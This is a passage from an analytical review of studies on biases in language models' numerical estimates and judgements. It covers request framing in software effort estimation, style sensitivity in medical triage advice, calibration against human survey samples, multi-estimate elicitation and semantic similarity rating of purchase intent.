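For software projects, researchers have changed the form of the request itself. In an experiment from 2010, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik had asked some software professionals how much work a project would take. They asked others how much of it a team could complete in the first week, and then how much work would remain. The second group gave much lower estimates. Çalıklı and Alhamed (2025), in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, repeated this with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote 88 project descriptions, each with eight features from real open-source software, and gave every model each description in both versions. They also tried versions that mentioned two or four weeks instead of one. The median estimates, in working hours, were:

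| Model | Asked directly | One week mentioned | Two weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 | 150 | 220 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 | 150 | 195 | 360 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 135 | 180 | 300 |

Little of the difference comes from asking for the total work in the direct question and only the remaining work in the other versions. When GPT-4 was asked for the total in the one-week version as well, its median estimate was still only 270 hours.

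Before the main experiments, Çalıklı and Alhamed gave the models the original project from 2010, so the models' estimates can be compared with those of professionals. When the form of the request changed, the professionals' median estimate fell from 220 to 85 hours, a factor of 2.6. Gemini's fell from 160 to 80, a factor of 2, and GPT-4's fell from 2,000 to 120, a factor of 17. People are therefore also sensitive to the form of the request, though some models were much more so.

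Çalıklı and Alhamed attribute the lower estimates to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number that someone has mentioned and not move far enough away from it. They measure it by dividing the change in the estimate by the change in the number mentioned. A week is 30 working hours in their prompts, so for GPT-4 the step from one week to two gives

$$\frac{220-150}{60-30}\approx 2.3$$

The paper gives 3.5 for this step, but its own medians yield 2.3. The result usually lies between 0 and 1, and a value above 2 is odd because it means the estimate moved further than the anchor did. Another possibility is that GPT-4 counted in work periods. Its three estimates equal 5 one-week periods, 3.7 two-week periods and 3 four-week periods. Estimating a handful of periods per project, whatever their length, would produce answers like these. GPT-4 might also reasonably treat a question about the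 first week as evidence that the features are small.

The experiments show that the form of a request can change an estimate more than tenfold for the same project. They don't show that a model based its estimate on a similar-sounding project, because the prompts contained no such project. A test of that would include a project whose hours are known and vary how closely the new project's description resembles it. The experiments also don't show which estimates were better, since nobody measured the actual work. An estimate of 4,000 hours allows 500 for each feature, which seems far too much, but the lower figures could also be wrong.

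### The style of patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of 61 messages about cancer and 147 health questions from Reddit while trying to keep their medical content the same. The nine alterations included typing errors, extra spaces, all capitals, hesitant or dramatic language, and a change of the patient's gender. The researchers recorded whether four models, including GPT-4, advised each patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or have a test or another medical service. These outcomes are yes-or-no decisions, so the study doesn't measure numerical judgements.

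The models' advice varies somewhat even when the message stays the same, so the researchers used repeats of the original message as a baseline. Altering the message changed the advice about managing at home in about 7% more cases, on average, than repeating it did. Dramatic language had the largest effect (13%). Most of the alterations made the models more likely to tell patients to stay at home, including patients who clinicians said needed care.

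The effects of dramatic and hesitant language are hard to interpret because a language model rewrote those messages and could have altered their content. Hesitation might also matter medically if it means the patient is unsure about a symptom. Simple programs inserted the extra spaces and changed the capitals. These edits can't add medical information, but they still changed the advice about managing at home in 5% to 6% more cases, which is good evidence that irrelevant features of a text affect the models' decisions.

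The study is weaker evidence that surface similarity explains the results. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test such models on medical exam questions, which are far from tasks like judging how serious a case is. A message with odd spacing looks even less like an exam question. But the study didn't test whether models gave an altered message the advice that suits a familiar case written in a similar style. The alterations could simply have made the models less reliable.

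People can be sensitive to style too. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students, whom they describe as clinicians. They conclude that the models were more sensitive to gender and style, and the students to summaries and conversations that a language model had written. Their measure makes the first conclusion doubtful. They used mutual information, which indicates how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. If a reader says yes to a share *p* of the original messages, it can't exceed

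$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This score is 0.10 for a model that recommends managing at home to 2% of patients, and 0.67 for a person who recommends it to 40%. The model would score lower even if neither ever changed an answer. The actual models recommended managing at home to almost nobody, so their low scores don't show that style affected them more than it affected people.

### Quantities missing from the training text

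The patient studies used decisions, and the software study had no correct answers. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for numbers that could be checked but were unlikely to be in their training data. They calculated 178 statistics from databases on health, salaries and company finance. Most describe groups with one to three randomly chosen characteristics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. A model that has learned how diabetes and weight are related could still make a sensible estimate.

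The models were from 2024 and 2025. As a simple baseline, the researchers took the average of a few randomly chosen members of the same group. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than this average:

| Number of cases in the baseline | Salaries | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
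| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

A baseline built from five cases is a low standard. If the weights in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people typically differs from the true average by about 7 kg (0.8 × 20/√5), and the average of thirty by about 3 kg. For company finance, more cases didn't make the baseline more accurate, perhaps because a few huge companies dominate the averages and a small sample usually doesn't include them. Most models' average errors were at least as large as the five-case baseline's, and some were much larger.

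Each model also had to express its uncertainty as a probability distribution. If a model is well calibrated, a quarter of the true values fall in the lowest quarter of its distributions. For every model, more than a quarter did, which means the models tended to overestimate. In finance, too many true values fell in the highest quarter as well, so the distributions were too narrow. Greater certainty was associated with greater accuracy in health, but not reliably in the other two areas.

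Despite these errors, the estimates were useful in combination with data. Adding five real cases to o4-mini's estimate gave a better result than the five cases alone for about 70% of the statistics in each area. Overconfidence limits this benefit. Suppose a model estimates an average weight of 80 kg with a standard error of 3 kg, and a small sample gives 90 kg with a standard error of 9 kg. The usual Bayesian method weights each figure by one over its squared error:

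$$\frac{80/3^2+90/9^2}{1/3^2+1/9^2}=81$$

If the truth is 90 kg and the model was wrongly certain, the data barely correct it.

Changing the general instructions or how the model was asked for the distribution made little difference to accuracy. But Renda and colleagues didn't reword the descriptions of the groups, so their results can't show whether surface similarity caused the errors. Their data would allow a partial test, which is to check whether estimates are too high for groups below the national average and too low for groups above it. That pattern would be expected if a model carried over a well-known figure, such as the average weight of all US adults, to a group whose description sounds similar.

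### When a consistent error does harm

A consistent error does the most harm when the person using the estimate has no true value to compare it with. Errors in duration are among the easiest to catch, because anyone can time a task. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13 times to 2.3 times, although the later tasks were different. Software teams learn the actual cost of a project only months later, and never learn what the projects they rejected would have cost. If a model tells a patient to stay at home, the clinic may not hear from the patient again, and so may not learn whether the advice was right.

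The number of decisions matters because random errors tend to cancel and consistent ones don't. Suppose every estimate of a repair time is *b* hours too long on average, and the estimates also have independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ hours. The typical error in the average of *N* estimates is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If estimates of repair time are too high by an average of 2 hours (*b* = 2) and also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 hours (σ = 10), the root-mean-square error for a single repair is 10.2 hours, and the random variation makes the consistent error hard to notice. Over 10,000 repairs, the random errors mostly cancel, but the average estimate is still about 2 hours too high. A company that plans with these estimates will set aside about 20,000 hours too many.

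Using several models helps only if their errors differ. All the models in *OpenEstimate* tended to overestimate, and mentioning a single week lowered the estimates of all three models in the software experiments. Agents that work together can also copy each other's mistakes. The August study of coding agents describes the AI Village project, where agents' estimates of elapsed time typically came within 2 minutes of an estimate they had just seen from another agent. The difference was 19 minutes in comparable cases where they had not just seen an estimate.

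An error that is the same for everyone is often easy to correct. If a clinic invites all patients with an estimated severity of at least 5 out of 10, and every estimate is a point too low, the clinic can lower the threshold to 4. If the estimates are too low only for women, no single threshold is correct for both women and men. The models understate differences between countries, which would cause the same problem for anyone who used their estimates to allocate aid.

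In *The Medium is the Message*, extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Removing mentions of gender might not have solved this, because the advice also differed between patients whom the models inferred to be male or female from the remaining text. A check of average accuracy could miss such errors. For the cancer messages and Reddit questions, overall accuracy didn't change, even though the models wrongly advised more patients to stay at home.

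## Attempts to correct the estimates

The simplest way to correct a model's error about a group of people is to tell the model about it. Other methods adjust the model's numbers afterwards without changing the model, or change the form of its answers. Written reasoning and estimates from hidden states also reduce some errors, but not reliably.

### One sentence about sub-Saharan Africa

Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted that people in four sub-Saharan countries were about as satisfied with their lives as similar Americans, or even more so. In the survey, they were much less satisfied. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct this by context injection. In one arm of their experiment, the prompts included a sentence saying that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. In the other arm, they did not. The researchers chose Claude because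 it had generalised least from the fabricated papers, which they hoped would limit side effects. They used profiles of 1,000 people from each of 14 countries:

| Group | Countries | Models' usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe | Too high |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico | Too low |
| Others | Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar, United States | Small |

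With the sentence, Claude's predictions for all four sub-Saharan countries were significantly lower than for similar Americans, and its average error for those countries fell substantially. The predictions were still too high, which isn't surprising, because "lower" could mean 0.2 points or 2.

The errors also changed in Latin America and in the third group, which the sentence didn't mention. Pataranutaporn and colleagues add in their preprint that Claude may have started to weigh income and health differently, although they call the evidence early.

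### Why the correction spread

Similarity-based generalisation would predict this kind of spillover. If a model lowers its estimate for Kenyans, it should also lower its estimates for people with similar descriptions. For example, if the estimate for Kenyans falls by 1 point, and 30% of that change carries over to people in Myanmar and 5% to Canadians, their estimates fall by 0.3 and 0.05 points. The effect could also differ within a country, because the profile of a Mexican who has gone without food may resemble a typical Kenyan profile more than a rich Mexican's does. Within each country, estimates would then fall most for poor people, and income would seem to matter more.

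There are other explanations. The sentence compares regions, so a reader could infer that satisfaction is higher elsewhere and raise the estimates for Latin America. Raising them would be right for Mexico and Colombia. The sentence might also make the model give more weight to the country and less to the rest of the profile. Or perhaps any additional sentence would have changed the answers. The experiment had no placebo arm, such as one with a sentence about rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa, to test this.

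The direction of the changes would help distinguish these explanations. Similarity should lower the estimates, more for Myanmar than for Canada, while the comparison between regions should raise them. However, the researchers summarise the errors by group, which can hide the change for Myanmar because it is grouped with four much richer countries.

Claude's response to a plausible sentence also makes it more likely that its flat line in the unicorn experiment showed disbelief.

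A user could avoid most of the spillover between countries by adding the sentence only to prompts about sub-Saharan Africa. But someone has to know about the error first, and the researchers knew about it because they had answers from thousands of people in those countries.

### Correcting an average with a human sample

*Statistical calibration* uses real people's answers to correct a model's predictions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. A model makes predictions for a large population, and researchers question a small sample of people from that population. They compare the model's predictions for the sample with the real answers to measure its average error, then subtract that error from the estimate for the whole population.

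Suppose the model's mean prediction of life satisfaction is 7.3 for the whole population. In the sample, the model's mean is 7.2, but people's own ratings average 6.1. The model is therefore 1.1 points too high in the sample, and the corrected mean for the population is

$$7.3-(7.2-6.1)=6.2$$

The same calculation can start from people's answers, as 6.1 + (7.3 − 7.2) = 6.2. The model contributes only the 0.1 points in parentheses, its estimate of how much less satisfied the sample is than the population. The result would be the same if every prediction were another two points too high.

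In the general formula, a factor λ controls how much of the model's information to use:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{population}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here *Y* stands for people's answers and *f* for the model's predictions. The example above uses a λ of 1. A λ of 0.5 would give 6.15, and a λ of 0 would leave out the model's predictions. Researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a model whose predictions are unrelated to people's answers gets a λ close to 0.

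The sample alone would already give an unbiased estimate. The benefit of adding the model is precision, and its size depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a rule of thumb for well-scaled predictions and a very large population file:

$$n_{\text{effective}}\approx\frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

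*R*² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. If it is 0.10, a sample of 1,000 people combined with the predictions is as informative as a sample of about 1,110 without them.

Actual gains have been about this size. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census data for the wider population. When estimating averages, statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which combining 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275 human decisions.

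*Beyond the Mean* shows what can happen with a very small sample. Its researchers used answers from 74 South Koreans to correct simulated answers for another 1,392. The participants had rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19 from 1 to 4. The table shows the average ratings for the least accurate way of prompting the model and for one that was already accurate:

| | False claims | True claims |
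|---|---|---|
| People | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| Least accurate simulation | 1.77 | 3.45 |
| The same, corrected | 2.12 | 3.08 |
| Accurate simulation | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| The same, corrected | 2.11 | 3.07 |

The correction greatly improved the bad simulation and slightly worsened the good one. The two corrected estimates were almost the same, presumably because they mostly reflect the answers of the 74 people, whose average happened to be a little off. Someone with only those 74 answers could not have known which simulation was better left uncorrected.

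Calibration can also correct estimated effects, such as the exaggerated effect of education on life satisfaction. Predictions that are accurate for most people can still distort an effect if their errors are related to the characteristic in question. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. Using them without correction biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In Wei and Zhu's tests, however, calibration generally improved precision less for effects than for averages.

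### Where samples are scarcest

The method assumes that the sample and the large population file represent the same population, after weighting if necessary. The model must not have learned from the answers in the sample, and the sample must be large enough to measure the error reliably. Even then, the corrected average in any one study can be wrong by chance.

The first assumption rules out the most tempting use, measuring the error in one country to correct predictions for another. Suppose a model predicts 7.0 for Mexicans, who report 7.5, and 6.5 for Ethiopians, who report 5. Applying the Mexican correction to Ethiopia would raise the prediction to 7.0 and increase the error from 1.5 to 2.0. Wei and Zhu warn that their method does not justify extrapolating to a different population.

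Researchers can instead estimate how the error depends on people's characteristics, and then correct each prediction separately. This would allow opposite corrections for Mexicans and Ethiopians, but only if the sample includes both. For a country without a sample, researchers would have to base the correction on countries that seem similar, and they would again have to decide which similarities are relevant.

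Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that good surveys of well-being are often difficult to carry out or too expensive in poorer countries. A substitute for a survey would be most useful in those countries, but the models' predictions were worst there. Hullman and colleagues report that models often predict less accurately for groups with little presence online, which would reduce the benefit of adding a model's predictions to whatever sample exists.

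An unfamiliar question raises a similar problem even in a well-studied population. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a survey that asks whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether gas stoves should be banned. A model might predict individual answers well for the first question and badly for the second, but nobody can tell before people have answered. Hullman and colleagues point out that once researchers have enough answers to measure the model's error, they may no longer need the model.

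### Asking for five estimates

Unlike calibration, asking a model for several estimates requires no human answers, only a longer prompt. The idea comes from research on people, whose accuracy can improve when they make several estimates of the same quantity and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. One example describes Tomasz, who hikes most weekends with a camera and keeps a notebook of bird species. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer.

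Tomasz's description is a test of judgement by resemblance, much like that of Tom W. He sounds like a birdwatcher, so people may think he is more likely to be a truck driver *and* a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver, even though the combination cannot be more likely. Asking for five estimates had no confirmed effect on this error. Asking about the separate and combined statements in one prompt lowered the probability of the combined statement relative to the single one by 2.3 to 3.4 points in four set-ups, two of which were the same Gemini model with different amounts of reasoning.

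Jhang confirmed an effect in 11 of 45 preregistered tests, not all of which compared the two formats. Only one effect clearly exceeded the preset threshold for a meaningful difference, and it was harmful. In that test, the models were told that something had happened and then asked for the probability that it had, so the right answer was 100%. With five estimates, the average error rose by 10.7 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

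The results for anchoring were just as mixed. Jhang gave the models a number from an unrelated random-number generator before they estimated a quantity, and measured its influence on a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means the estimate moves in full proportion to the number. Five estimates reduced the influence from 0.95 to 0.34 for the small model Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

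A follow-up with four mostly small models separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. In the updating problems, the models had to revise a probability in the light of evidence. In the framing problems, they had to work out a result that the prompt described in either positive or negative terms. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Request | Updating | Framing |
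|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for five estimates increased the error on updating problems and seemed to greatly reduce it on framing problems. But the improvement with weighted estimates came mainly from one model, Gemma 4, whose framing error fell by 31.5 points, while the average error of the other three models rose by 2.8 points. Asking for weights increased the error on both kinds of problem, but using them had little effect. When Jhang averaged the same five estimates with and without their weights, the error changed by less than 0.1 points.

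Letting the models give any probabilities, which Jhang then rescaled, reduced the average error on questions with three possible answers, exactly one of which was true. The error was 7.4 points, compared with 8.7 when the models had to give probabilities that added up to 100%. There was no confirmed improvement in how often the models gave the highest probability to the right answer.

Five estimates in one response are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Even independent estimates would keep any error they share, such as a bias towards a familiar case.

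### Turning a written answer into a rating

Models asked for a rating tend to choose the same few numbers. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, let the model answer in words instead. In their method, *semantic similarity rating*, the model plays a consumer of a certain age, income and so on, looks at a proposed product, and writes how likely it is to buy it. An embedding model then compares this answer with five reference statements, one for each rating from 1 (very unlikely to buy) to 5 (very likely). The probability of each rating *r* is

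$$p_r\propto\cos(\text{answer},\text{reference}_r)-\min_k\cos(\text{answer},\text{reference}_k)$$

If the five cosine similarities are 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.66, subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.16. These correspond to probabilities of about 0%, 8%, 21%, 38% and 33%, and an average rating of 4.0. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would be almost equal and the average would be 3.2, because even opposite statements about buying a product have similar embeddings. Frias found the same weakness with reversed instructions. Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of reference statements to make it less dependent on particular wording.

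They tested the method on 57 personal care product surveys with 9,300 participants in the US. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The first column gives the correlation between the model's average product ratings and people's, as a percentage of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human ratings. The second column shows how closely the model's distribution of ratings within a survey matches people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

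| Method | Correlation achieved | Match of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| Model writes an answer, then rates it | 85% | 0.72 |
| Model writes an answer, embeddings rate it | 90% | 0.88 |

When asked for a number, GPT-4o mostly chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. Some of the compression in direct ratings may therefore come from asking for a single number. Much of the improvement also appeared without embeddings, when GPT-4o rated its own written answers, provided that the instructions included examples of how to rate them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods achieved similar correlations, and on product relevance, the model's ratings of its written answers achieved a higher one (91% against 82%).

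A realistic distribution of ratings is also weak evidence that a model can predict what people want. When the researchers removed the consumer's characteristics from Gemini's prompts, its ratings matched the human distribution very closely, at 0.91, but the correlation it achieved fell from 92% to 50%. Gemini gave nearly every product the high ratings that people usually give, without distinguishing well between good and bad products.

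The authors have a commercial interest in the method. Two of the nine work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products and could save money on consumer surveys, and the other seven work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy. The surveys came from a leading personal care company that the paper doesn't name. The authors adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys and acknowledge that the statements might work less well for others.

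Semantic similarity rating's sensitivity to the wording of its reference statements is a serious limitation, judging by *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026). In the paper's tests, writing those statements in natural rather than formal language changed accuracy by 29 percentage points. The method gave exactly the expected rating in 65% to 77% of 69 test cases, compared with 87% when Claude rated the text and 83% when GPT-4o did. The variance of its ratings was about four times that of the language models' ratings. The paper treats this as an advantage because the models understate uncertainty, but a less accurate method can also produce more varied ratings by making more mistakes.

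### Why similarity can work for familiar products

Semantic similarity rating uses similarity for a task that suits it. The embedding model compares an answer such as "I'd probably buy it" with statements such as "It's very likely that I'd buy it" to measure how strong an intention the answer expresses. It doesn't compare a new toothpaste with an old one to predict whether people will buy it. The meaning of the words is what matters when rating an answer's strength of intention, so semantic similarity and relevant similarity largely coincide.

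The prediction comes from the language model that writes the answer. Maier and colleagues think this works for products such as toothpaste because the training data probably contains many reviews and online discussions of them. A model can learn from these what people on a tight budget say about an expensive toothpaste, even if the product is new.

The model may have nothing comparable to draw on when it rates an unfamiliar kind of product, and the researchers caution that their method can't make up for this. The method would still turn whatever the model wrote into a plausible spread of ratings. It would do the same if the model were asked about the life satisfaction of a person with a dinosaur companion, and the result would look more like real survey data than a single number does.
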